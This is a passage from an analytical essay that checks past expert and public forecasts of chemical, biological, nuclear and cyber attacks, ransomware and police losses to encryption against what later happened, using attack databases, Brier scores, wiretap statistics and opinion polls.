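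The figure in the first row is more than twice the number of attacks. Fewer than a quarter of the attacks are known to have killed anyone, and known deaths average about 16 a year worldwide. Binder thinks the real death toll is probably higher, because there is too little public information to count the deaths in 28 of the attacks. The database relies entirely on open sources, so it misses plots that governments have kept secret.

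Chemicals account for 83.5% of the attacks. Biological agents account for 28 attacks in 35 years, and since 2011 all of these have used toxins (poisons made by living things, such as ricin) rather than living microbes. Radiological attacks make up 1.7%, or about five, and the last was in 2009. There has been no nuclear attack, though about 3% of all events involved an attempt to get nuclear material.

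The 284 attacks vary widely. Anti-abortion activists carried out 22 of them, usually with butyric acid, which smells of vomit and can close a clinic for days. These were crimes with victims, but they have almost nothing to do with what Lugar's respondents were asked about. A base rate for chemical terrorism that includes them will overstate the likelihood of a poison gas attack in a crowded station.

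The START database begins in 1990, so it leaves out one of the largest bioterrorist incidents in American history. In 1984, members of a religious cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025, *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*). *From pandemics to preparedness* repeats a longer count, which found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019. This count and START's use different rules and cover different years, but both come to less than one attack a year.

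CBRN events became more common in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000. Three groups produced most of the peaks in attacks: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. The count also spiked in 1998, when the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group. It reported only two others in the 35 years covered, so this spike probably reflects what Beijing chose to publish. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any type, and every attack recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

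At least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43%, happened during an insurgency. Binder criticises researchers for grouping insurgents with terrorists for decades, although insurgents often have more money and a safer place to work. Few organisations that already use violence try to get CBRN weapons. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) calls the pursuit of these weapons by non-state actors rare "despite the alarmism of the policy community".

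On the scale from "none known" to "widespread", chemical attacks of some kind by non-state actors were regular for most of the period, and biological attacks were rare. No non-state actor is known to have set off a nuclear explosion or a city-wide dirty bomb.

### Whether the chemical forecast came true

Lugar asked for the probability of "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". This question fails the clairvoyance test because even someone who could see the future would have to ask what counts as major, how many deaths are numerous, and whether an insurgent army in a civil war is a terrorist group.

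The events in Iraq and Syria fall close to these boundaries. In 2007, two years after the survey, al-Qaeda in Iraq began setting off truck bombs loaded with chlorine. They killed many people, but mostly through the explosion. The database's column for total fatalities adds up to 980 for the years to 2020, while Binder's total from the same database is 546 for a longer period, most likely because the larger figure includes people killed by blast. A reader who counts every death at the scene could say that the forecast came true within two years.

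Islamic State later carried out 37 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria, some with mustard agent it made itself. Most of the attacks came after the ten-year period ended in early 2015. The deadliest chemical attack of the decade killed hundreds of people with sarin at Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, and would meet any definition of "major". But the United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian army, and the question did not cover attacks by states.

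Most of the chemical attacks known to have killed anyone were small. Across all agents, the 65 fatal attacks average about eight known deaths each. The respondents were surely imagining something at least as deadly as Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13, so "probably not" is the fairest verdict. If the answer is yes instead, the Brier score of the median chemical forecast rises from 0.02 to 0.72, and the average for all four medians rises from 0.07 to 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

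*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory reanalysis of the survey, treats all four attacks as not having occurred, which is defensible. But at one point it says that nearly twenty years have passed without any CBRN events, which is plainly wrong on START's figures. There was a long series of small chemical attacks in war zones, which none of Lugar's probability questions covered.

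### How much the missing attacks prove

Booker and colleagues are right about most of the survey's weaknesses. Lugar and his staff chose people they knew, whom one organiser called "elites", so the results cannot be generalised to the whole profession. The group also seems to have leaned towards doing more to stop the spread of these weapons, as 79% of the 84 people who answered thought their own country was spending too little on it and none thought it was spending too much.

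Answers also bunched around 50%. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges. Lugar published only the ranges, but most of these people probably wrote exactly 50%, and many probably meant "I don't know". On the question about a nuclear attack within ten years, 16% of answers fell in that range. If all of them were exactly 50%, discarding them would lower the mean from 29% to 25%.

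The reanalysts estimated that the kind of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between respondents. Several of the differences Lugar reported are also noise, including the slightly higher likelihood of a biological attack than a nuclear one.

Most writers who later cited the survey ignored these problems. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it up to mid-2023, and only 14 explicitly criticised it. Of the 94 that quoted specific results, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

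Lugar wrote that the respondents' answers suggested a combined risk of some CBRN attack "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. The 50% figure is much quoted, but nobody had asked the respondents to estimate the combined risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, nevertheless cites it as the experts' estimate. The reanalysts could not find any combination of means or medians that produces the two figures. However, multiplying the median chances of *no* attack, which treats the four risks as independent, and subtracting from one gives 48% for five years and 67% for ten, which round to 50% and 70%. If Lugar's staff did this, they used a method that Lugar rejected in the same paragraph because the risks are not independent.

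The reanalysis is weaker on whether the experts were right. Booker and colleagues treated the mean five-year forecasts as rates and calculated the chance of no attack in three such periods. That chance was 61% for nuclear attacks and 44% for dirty bombs, with biological and chemical attacks in between. They conclude that the experts' averages were "no better than flipping a coin".

If the experts' average forecast was correct, there was a 61% chance of fifteen years without such an attack. The absence of an attack was therefore unsurprising and does not count against the forecast. It would count against the forecast if the chance had been something like 5%.

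The reanalysts made a similar calculation for individual answers. If a respondent who put the chance of an attack at 15% every five years was right, there was a 52% chance of seeing none in twenty years. For a respondent who said 55%, the chance of seeing none was 4%. The absence of attacks is therefore strong evidence against the most alarmed respondents' answers but very little evidence against the typical answer. The reanalysts concluded that nearly everybody should have answered below about 10%, which goes well beyond what this evidence supports.

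Considering all four attacks together is a stricter test of the forecasts. If the ten-year forecasts were all correct and independent, the chance that none of the attacks would happen in the decade was 33% using the medians and 20% using the means. Extending the mean five-year forecasts to twenty years lowers the chance to about 2%, but the respondents did not forecast attacks over that long a period, and the risks are linked because all four depend partly on whether a capable group exists.

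The reanalysts also updated the forecasts, starting from the original answers. Ten years without a nuclear attack lowered the mean from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, given the quality of the survey, but it is a better guide than the coin comparison to how much a decade without an attack should change a forecast.

The median forecast of 20% for a nuclear attack was fairly close to the result of a simple statistical rule. In 2005 the world had gone sixty years since Nagasaki without a nuclear attack, and Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives a 14% chance of one in the following ten years. The rule tends to overestimate the chance of exotic events, so this is only weak support for the forecast. The forecast of 40% for a dirty bomb looks much worse. START has recorded only about five radiological attacks or attempts since 1990, none of which is known to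 have killed anyone or came close to affecting a major portion of a city. An expert who said 40% was giving a chance of about 5% a year to an attack far larger than any on record. That is better evidence of exaggeration than the ten years without an attack, though neither is proof.

### Other forecasts whose time has run out

One of Lugar's respondents, the political scientist Graham Allison, had already made a bolder prediction. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), he judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not if the world stayed on its current path. No such attack happened. Allison can partly defend the forecast because governments did tighten the security of nuclear material in the following years, but the condition also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

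Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, tried to show the reasoning behind such a number. His 2006 model combined the number of capable groups, how often they would try to get nuclear material, and their chance of success at each stage. With one plausible set of inputs, it gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in ten years. This nearly matches the mean in Lugar's survey, but Bunn's paper cites that survey, so the result is not independent confirmation.

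John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the danger is wildly overstated, used the same kind of arithmetic. He listed twenty things a terrorist group would have to do to set off a nuclear bomb. A group with an even chance of succeeding at each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of completing all twenty. A hundred such attempts would have about a 0.01% chance of producing an explosion.

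Righetti uses this pair as an example of experts who reach vastly different conclusions from similar models. They disagree mostly about the inputs. If the chance at each of Mueller's twenty steps is 90% instead of 50%, the chance of completing them all rises from one in a million to 12%. For most of the steps, nobody has data good enough to choose between those two figures. Mueller's method also assumes that the steps are independent. But a group that has bought enriched uranium without being caught is probably competent and well connected, so its chances at the later steps are better than average. A model like Bunn's needs a figure for how many capable groups are trying, and the true number may be zero for long periods.

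The absence of an attack since 2006 favours Mueller's estimate over Bunn's, but only slightly. If Bunn's illustrative rate had held for two decades, there would still have been a 50% chance of no attack, compared with practically 100% on Mueller's figures. Twenty years without an attack therefore shift the odds towards Mueller's estimate by a factor of two, while the two estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

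In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress made the most official forecast of this kind. It warned that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction would more likely than not occur somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It also said that terrorists were more likely to be able to get and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The report drew heavy press coverage. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* takes the danger seriously but says the report's text arguably did not substantiate the prediction. The commission itself accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were rudimentary.

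No attack of the kind the commission evidently had in mind happened by the deadline. But this is another forecast that, read literally, is worded too loosely to be judged right or wrong, even by someone who knew everything that happened. The legal definition of "weapon of mass destruction" in the United States includes ordinary bombs, and in 2013 federal prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using such a weapon. The forecast's wording does not rule out counting that attack, though it would be silly to give the commission credit for it.

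In February 2010, before the deadline, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, argued that the commission had exaggerated the bioterrorist threat. It pointed to the trouble that both states and Aum Shinrikyo had making and spreading biological weapons. The material in the 2001 anthrax letters, an apparent counterexample, appeared to come from an American biodefence laboratory with resources far beyond any terrorist group's. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* questions another assumption in the commission's warning, that terrorists want to use biology for mass killing. Participants in policy debates had taken this for granted with little analysis of who the attackers would be.

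Experts on biological weapons disagreed about how likely an attack is. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) starts from the premise that weighing the security risks of biological research requires some idea of that likelihood. It reports a modified Delphi survey of 59 American experts in biology and security. In this kind of survey, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers, and then answer again, which pools opinion while limiting the influence of the most outspoken participants. Among other things, the experts estimated the chance of a large-scale biological weapons attack within ten years.

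After two rounds, there was still "large disagreement" among the experts about the threat, according to *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a presentation to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. The experts judged an attack by a state significantly less likely than one by terrorists or other non-state actors. Among non-state groups, they ranked religious extremists as the most likely attackers, though not by a significant margin. The ten years ended in 2025 without a large-scale attack, so the ranking remains untested. Once again, the absence of an attack is strong evidence only against the very high estimates.

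In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against this in 2017, in the best-known wager on the subject. The terms allowed for an event that began by the end of 2020, and COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties. Rees won if the virus came from a laboratory rather than passing to people from animals, but scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about its origin.

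The dispute hardly matters for a count of misuse. Rees's prediction covered both accidents and attacks, which was sensible for someone worried about the total danger from biotechnology. If the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, Rees was right about "bioerror", but the forecast of bioterrorism would remain unfulfilled because the event wasn't a deliberate attack.

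## Forecasts about cyberattack and encryption

From about 1990, American officials and their advisers also warned that terrorists or hostile states could attack the country through its computers. Many called such an attack an "electronic Pearl Harbor", after Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941. In the 1990s the FBI also predicted that encryption would let criminals and terrorists talk without any risk of being overheard. There is much more evidence for judging these two warnings than for forecasts of CBRN terrorism, because computer attacks and encrypted messages are common.

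### The warning of an electronic Pearl Harbor

*Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, said computers already controlled power delivery, communications, aviation and financial services. It warned that tomorrow's terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". The panel thought the country had been lucky so far, and the Los Angeles Times quoted its view that "our luck will soon run out". The same year, the security writer Winn Schwartau used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" before Congress.

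In January 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, adopted the phrase. Government Executive (1997) reported that the task force wanted the Defense Department to spend $3 billion over five years on stronger networks. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Coming Cyberwar* reported that the task force also predicted that by 2005 the capability to attack American information systems would be "widespread" among terrorists, organised criminals and foreign spy agencies. The prediction did not cover whether these groups would use that capability.

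Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, gave the best-known version in October 2012. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Panetta (2012) told business executives that a cyberattack by a state or a violent extremist group could be as destructive as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. He said attackers might derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst case, they would do several of these things at once, together with a physical attack, causing a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that killed people and paralysed the nation.

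Panetta gave no probability and no date, and nearly every sentence about the attack contained the word "could". He also spent much of the speech arguing for a cybersecurity bill that was stuck in Congress. The real attacks he cited were much milder than his scenarios. Attackers had recently slowed the websites of American banks, and a virus called Shamoon had ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats* said that the supposedly newly declassified material had been on security websites since August.

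Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the title's analogy from 1991 to 2016. They found that its meaning hardly changed, that government officials did the most to spread it, and that the claims often lacked evidence and were vague about who would attack.

### The sceptics' case

George Smith argued against the warning in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a 1998 article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He disputed a much-repeated figure of 250,000 hacker intrusions into Pentagon computers in 1995. The Pentagon had received about 500 reports, which its analysts multiplied by 500 because they assumed that victims reported only 0.2% of intrusions. The scientist who had led the investigation of one famous break-in called the figure bogus, because even the original reports included users' own mistakes and harmless probes. Smith also noted that a main author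 of the 1997 task force report was an executive at a company that sold computer security services.

Smith argued on technical grounds that viruses make poor weapons, because they spread unpredictably, they can infect the attacker's own side, and sabotaging a particular system takes inside knowledge of it. He therefore thought it "quite likely that no one would notice" if an army did release viruses in a war.

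Later events have supported Smith's reasoning better than his conclusion. The most costly attack on record spread far beyond its target and infected companies in the attacker's own country, as he said such a weapon would, but many people noticed it.

### Two surveys with deadlines

Most of these warnings can't be scored, but two surveys asked about predictions with deadlines. For *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) surveyed 1,286 technology experts and other interested people in autumn 2004. They asked about a prediction that at least one "devastating attack" would hit the information infrastructure or the country's power grid within ten years. Of the respondents, 66% agreed, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the prediction, and the rest gave no answer.

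No attack by late 2014 could fairly be called "devastating." Websites went down, and thieves stole huge amounts of data, but no attacker is known to have caused a blackout in the United States. Still, "devastating" would be too vague to pass the clairvoyance test, and some people challenged the prediction because they didn't expect deaths or a very long outage.

Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and capacity to defend itself. "Widespread harm" meant significant loss of life, or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Of 1,642 respondents, 61% said yes.

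The answer is probably no, although it is close on cost. The share of respondents who said yes cannot be given a Brier score because it is not a probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 55% and someone who is certain will both say yes. Not everyone answered the question as written. One chief executive who said yes explained that the risks would be there, but declined to say that such an attack would have happened. Others said yes because they thought major attacks had already occurred, citing Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.

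### What states did

The warning's prediction about power grids came true in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of systems at three regional electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They had gained access months earlier through email attachments. Engineers restored power by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A year later, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. American prosecutors have charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

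The same Russian unit caused another outage in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Panetta had described this combination of electronic and physical attack as the worst case, but the missiles did nearly all the damage. Grid attacks belong in the "rare" category because they caused three blackouts in a decade, all in one country at war.

The most expensive attack also began in Ukraine. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid destructive software, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the files, even for victims who paid. It spread within hours to companies in dozens of countries, including the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

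The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion, from a White House assessment. The government never published how it reached that figure, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. The 2020 American indictment gives a firmer but narrower figure of nearly $1 billion for three victims. Even at $10 billion, the cost falls short of the "tens of billions" in Pew's question, and the attack didn't stop Ukraine from defending itself.

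The warnings were right that states would attack civilian infrastructure and that the costs could reach billions of dollars. No attack has paralysed a nation, although many have shut down large companies for weeks. The warnings about terrorists have also been wrong so far. Extremist groups have defaced websites and published stolen lists of names, but none is known to have killed anyone through a computer attack.

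Lawson and Middleton report the argument that fixation on a spectacular attack also left the United States watching for the wrong kind of threat in 2016, when Russian hackers stole and leaked emails during the presidential election. In *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019), they suggest that a serious attack will probably begin with an ordinary email. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine began that way.

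### What is known of deaths

Most of the evidence that cyberattacks kill people comes from hospitals. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A later study of hospital records found no significant rise in deaths.

Individual deaths are hard to attribute to cyberattacks. In 2020 a woman died in Germany after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital diverted her ambulance to another city. Newspapers called her death the first from ransomware, but prosecutors decided that she would probably have died anyway. The evidence is stronger in a London case from 2024, when criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for several hospitals. One of the hospital trusts concluded that a long wait for a test result had contributed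 to a patient's death.

Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. Nobody would notice these deaths one at a time, so the economists compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with similar patients who were not caught in one. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on small differences in death rates. It also leaves out younger patients and everyone outside the United States, so the true worldwide toll is likely to be higher. But the deaths are scattered over many hospitals and years, unlike those in the train derailments Panetta warned about.

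No mass-casualty cyberattack is known to have occurred in the 35 years since *Computers at Risk* was published. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the annual probability of such an attack is about 9%. The corrected version of Laplace's rule gives a 22% chance of one in the next ten years. Both figures are probably too high, as such estimates are for most exotic attacks, but AI-assisted hacking makes the past a less reliable guide.

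### Ransomware, a missed misuse

Panetta mentioned criminals who stole identities and business secrets, but he described a "greater danger" from states and extremists. Ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key, has since become one of the most damaging forms of computer crime.

Extortion by locking up computers dates back to at least 1989, when someone posted about 20,000 floppy disks, supposedly containing information about AIDS, to addresses around the world. The disks locked up the recipients' computers and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. The scheme failed, partly because programmers could work out the key from the software. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how public-key encryption, which uses one key to lock data and a different one to unlock it, would remove that weakness.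 They also foresaw that attackers might demand electronic money. Few people took much notice, which Young and Yung described as "neglect" in the title of a 2017 article looking back on the subject.

FBI director Louis Freeh came close to the idea a year after their paper. In *Encryption*, a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Freeh (1997) said that companies would want spare copies of their encryption keys in case a rogue employee used a key for extortion. He treated this as a reason for companies to buy the type of encryption the FBI preferred, rather than as a major threat.

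For years the main obstacle to ransomware was collecting the ransom. Banks can block or trace a transfer, and police can identify whoever collects from a post office box. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, let victims anywhere pay a stranger within minutes, and from 2013 the ransomware CryptoLocker showed how well this worked. Criminals then divided up the labour. Developers rented out ransomware for a share of each ransom, others sold access to networks they had already broken into, and the customers carried out the attacks. A gang no longer needed the skills to write its own software. From late 2019, gangs also stole files before locking them and threatened to publish them, which put pressure even on victims who had good backups.

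The closest thing yet to the attack on American infrastructure that officials had feared was also a ransomware attack. In May 2021 a gang infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution, and petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel as drivers stocked up. The company paid the gang a ransom of about $4.4 million. The gang wanted money and said publicly that it had not meant to cause trouble for society.

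Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. The decline may turn out to be smaller, because the company tends to raise its estimates as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts. The FBI received 3,156 ransomware complaints in 2024, but many victims never report an attack. Payments are only a small part of the damage. Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical bills, paid a $22 million ransom in 2024, and the attack cost its parent company about $3 billion that year.

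The computer scientist Jeremy Epstein, one of Pew's respondents, predicted much of this in 2014. He expected damage in the billions to manufacturers and utilities that would build up slowly and "be accepted as just another cost". The survey's question was about a single major attack, so a yes or no answer could not express his forecast.

### What the FBI predicted about encryption

Most of Freeh's 1997 statement concerned criminals who used encryption to keep secrets. Freeh said that if strong encryption spread without a way in for the police, it "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". In *Excerpts from Congressional Testimony of FBI Director Louis Freeh*, Freeh (1995) had called wiretapping crucial to the fight against drugs, terrorism and kidnapping, and said the police would be "unable to recover" if they lost it.

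The FBI proposed key recovery, in which a company or government office would keep a spare key for each encryption product and the police could get the key with a court order. To support the request, Freeh said encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-approved surveillance efforts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. He also said that over three years, computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2% to 7% of cases with electronic evidence. He gave four examples, but encryption had not prevented an arrest in two of them. One concerned a convicted spy, and the other a terrorist whose laptop the police seized when they arrested him.

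Congress never required key recovery, and in 2000 the government relaxed its limits on exporting strong encryption. The policy Freeh opposed therefore went ahead, so the forecast is easier to test than most.

### What the wiretap reports show

Since 2000, US law has required the annual report on court-approved wiretaps to include how often officers encountered encryption and how often it stopped them from reading or hearing the messages. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded 22 wiretaps that involved encryption in 2000, and officers got the plain text in all of them. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research centre at George Mason University, added up the reports for 2001 to 2014 and found that officers had encountered encryption in 147 of 32,539 wiretaps and failed to get past it in 15. When the 2010 figures came out, the computer scientist Matt Blaze wrote that despite the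 dire predictions, encryption had done little to hinder investigations.

The later figures are very different. The table combines state and federal wiretaps, using figures from the *Wiretap Report 2012*, the *Wiretap Report 2019* and the *Wiretap Report 2025*. The 2015 figures are as quoted in Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), and the 2022 figures come from the Administrative Office and its 2023 release.

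| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption met | Officers could not decipher it | Defeated, as share of authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | at most 4 | 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 14% |
| 2022 | 2,406 | 478 | 441 | 18% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

Encryption hardly affected wiretaps for fifteen years and then defeated a large and growing share of them. The most likely reason is that strong encryption was awkward to use until companies built it into ordinary products. In 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and receiver can undo, for all its users. Freeh's forecast was about widespread use of encryption, so the low numbers before then were not a fair test of it. Engadget took the 2015 figures to mean that fewer suspects used encryption than people might think, but that was badly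 out of date within four years.

### What the reports leave out

The police have long said that wiretap counts miss most of the problem. Motherboard reported that James Comey, then director of the FBI, and Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, had both called the reports a poor indicator, saying that investigators seldom seek a court order for a wiretap if they expect the intercepted communications to be unreadable. The number of authorised wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, which fits this account, but other factors also reduced the number. The Drug Enforcement Administration alone reported 741 fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2024, which it attributed to having cleared a backlog.

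The reports also leave out locked phones and wiretaps for foreign intelligence. An FBI spokesman told Motherboard that police had submitted about 4,000 devices for forensic analysis in the six months to March 2016, and that examiners could not unlock about 500 of them. The FBI later said it had failed to get into nearly 7,800 devices in one year, but in 2018 it admitted it had counted many of them more than once. The correct number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had conceded in 2015 that the bureau had "done a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015).

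Official reports undercount even the wiretaps that encryption defeated. They date the first to 2012, but emptywheel's *FBI Has Been Not Counting Encryption's Impact on Investigations* (2016) describes an unreported FBI case from 2005 or earlier. Agents could not read a group's encrypted emails and got a judge's permission to install software secretly on its computers. Freeh's claim of 12 frustrated efforts in 1996 is also hard to reconcile with an official total of zero for 2000, unless many of the 12 were intelligence wiretaps. In 2025, prosecutors sent in no data on 329 of the 1,735 authorised wiretaps. Leaving those out raises the share that encryption defeated from 28% to 35%.

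None of these numbers measures how many investigations failed. Officers who can't read a suspect's messages may still learn who the suspect called and when, or get the evidence from an informant or another person's phone. Wiretaps that ended in 2012 had led to 3,743 arrests by the end of that year. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 5,633, from about half as many authorised wiretaps. This increase is hard to reconcile with the devastation Freeh predicted, although arrests are a crude measure. Two districts accounted for almost a quarter of the 2025 arrests, and police now presumably choose cases where they expect a wiretap to work.

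Criminals now clearly make wide use of encryption, as Freeh predicted, though his prediction was about twenty years early. The larger claim, that the police would be unable to recover, looks like a false alarm for law enforcement as a whole. It may still be true of some crimes, such as the trade in images of child abuse, where the messages themselves are often the main evidence.

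## What the public expected, and why fear and frequency differ

In 1944, American pollsters began asking people about a third world war. John Mueller counted about 200 such polls in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (1979). Pollsters usually asked whether people expected the United States "to fight in another world war" within a stated period, from six months to fifty years. The share who said yes rose after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948, the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and the Berlin crisis of 1961, but no world war followed.

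Gallup later asked about nuclear war specifically, and Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* gives the answers up to 1998. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* quotes Gallup's 1980s figures on world war. *Will the U.S. Go to War?* (2019) reports a more recent answer from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll. Pew Research Center asked in 2010 what people expected by 2050, and YouGov asked about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism in late 2025.

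| Poll | Event and period | Share expecting it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, 1976 | US fights in a world war within 10 years | 43% | No |
| Gallup, April 1982 | US in a nuclear war within 10 years | 48% | No |
| Gallup, end of 1983 | World war within 10 years, chance of 50% or more | 52% | No |
| Gallup, 1991 | US in a nuclear war within 10 years | 28% | No |
| Gallup, June 1998 | US in a nuclear war within 10 years | 37% | No |
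| Pew, 2010 | World war by 2050 | 58% | Open |
| Pew, 2010 | Nuclear terrorist attack on the US by 2050 | 53% | Open |
| General Social Survey, 2018 | US fights in a world war within 10 years | 50% | Open until 2028 |
| YouGov, late 2025 | US in a nuclear war within 10 years | 46% | Open until 2035 |
| YouGov, late 2025 | Terrorists or criminals use a nuclear weapon in the US within 10 years | 44% | Open until 2035 |

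These percentages are shares of people, so they can't be given a Brier score. But if the chance of nuclear war had been 50% in every decade from 1982, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been only about 5%. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore fairly strong evidence that anyone who really believed those odds was too pessimistic.

It is less clear how many people believed anything of the kind, because poll answers depended on how the question was worded. In the mid-1940s, the Roper poll let respondents answer that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid" another big war. Fewer people in that poll expected a war within 25 or 30 years than expected one within ten years in polls that asked the usual question. In 1976 the General Social Survey asked half its sample about a "war" instead of a "world war", and 57% of that half said yes, compared with 43% of the other half. Mueller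 concluded that such polls can show expectations rising and falling but not how many people thought a war was coming. The answers do seem to reflect something real, since *Diminished Expectations* found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving money. Other differences between the two groups could explain that, though.

### Terrorism and cyberattack

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gallup repeatedly asked how likely it was that there would be "further acts of terrorism in the United States over the next several weeks" (wording from Gallup's *Attack on America*). The percentages below, from Gallup's *Terrorism*, combine "very likely" and "somewhat likely" answers.

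| Poll | Likely | What had just happened | What followed in the US within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 October 2001 | 85% | September 11 and the anthrax letters | More deaths from letters already posted |
| 22–23 March 2003 | 73% | Invasion of Iraq | No major attack |
| 16–19 June 2005 | 35% | Nothing comparable | No major attack |
| 7–10 July 2005 | 55% | London bombings | No major attack |
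| 8–9 December 2015 | 67% | San Bernardino shooting | A gunman wounded a Philadelphia policeman |
| 7–11 June 2017 | 60% | Attacks in Manchester and London | A gunman shot a congressman, and an attacker stabbed an airport policeman |

The public's expectations depended mostly on the most recent attack, even if it happened in another country. Whether they were right depends on what "acts of terrorism" means. American extremists commit arson and other small attacks in most years, so respondents who counted those should have said "likely" nearly every time, while respondents thinking only of another September 11 should always have said "unlikely".

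In a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, John Mueller and Mark Stewart report polls that asked whether an attack "causing large numbers of American lives to be lost" was likely in the near future. More than 70% of respondents thought so just after September 11, and about as many did in late 2013. The deadliest terrorist attack in the United States between September 11 and the paper's publication killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Most people would consider that a large number of deaths, but it is under 2% of the September 11 toll.

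The best-known terrorism polls measure worry and contain no forecast. Gallup asks how worried people are that they or someone in their family will become a victim. A person can reasonably worry about something that is very unlikely to happen, so no outcome would prove the answer wrong. Worry was also no guide to danger, since it was at its lowest recorded level, 24%, in April 2000, in the last such poll before September 11, and at 36% in 2021. Gallup's 2024 finding that 79% of Americans called cyberterrorism a "critical" threat contains no forecast either, nor does YouGov's finding that 65% were concerned about personally experiencing nuclear war.

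In spring 2016, a Pew poll found that about seven in ten Americans expected a major cyberattack on the country's public infrastructure within five years. The ransomware attack that led to the Colonial Pipeline shutdown came about five years later, in May 2021. The public was roughly right by the ordinary meaning of the poll's wording, although the attackers were after money.

### The same question put to different groups

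Comparing the public with specialists is fairer when both answer the same question with a number. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists, 41 superforecasters and a sample of the American public for such estimates about nuclear war in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers about harm from AI from a survey conducted in May and June 2026. The figures are medians.

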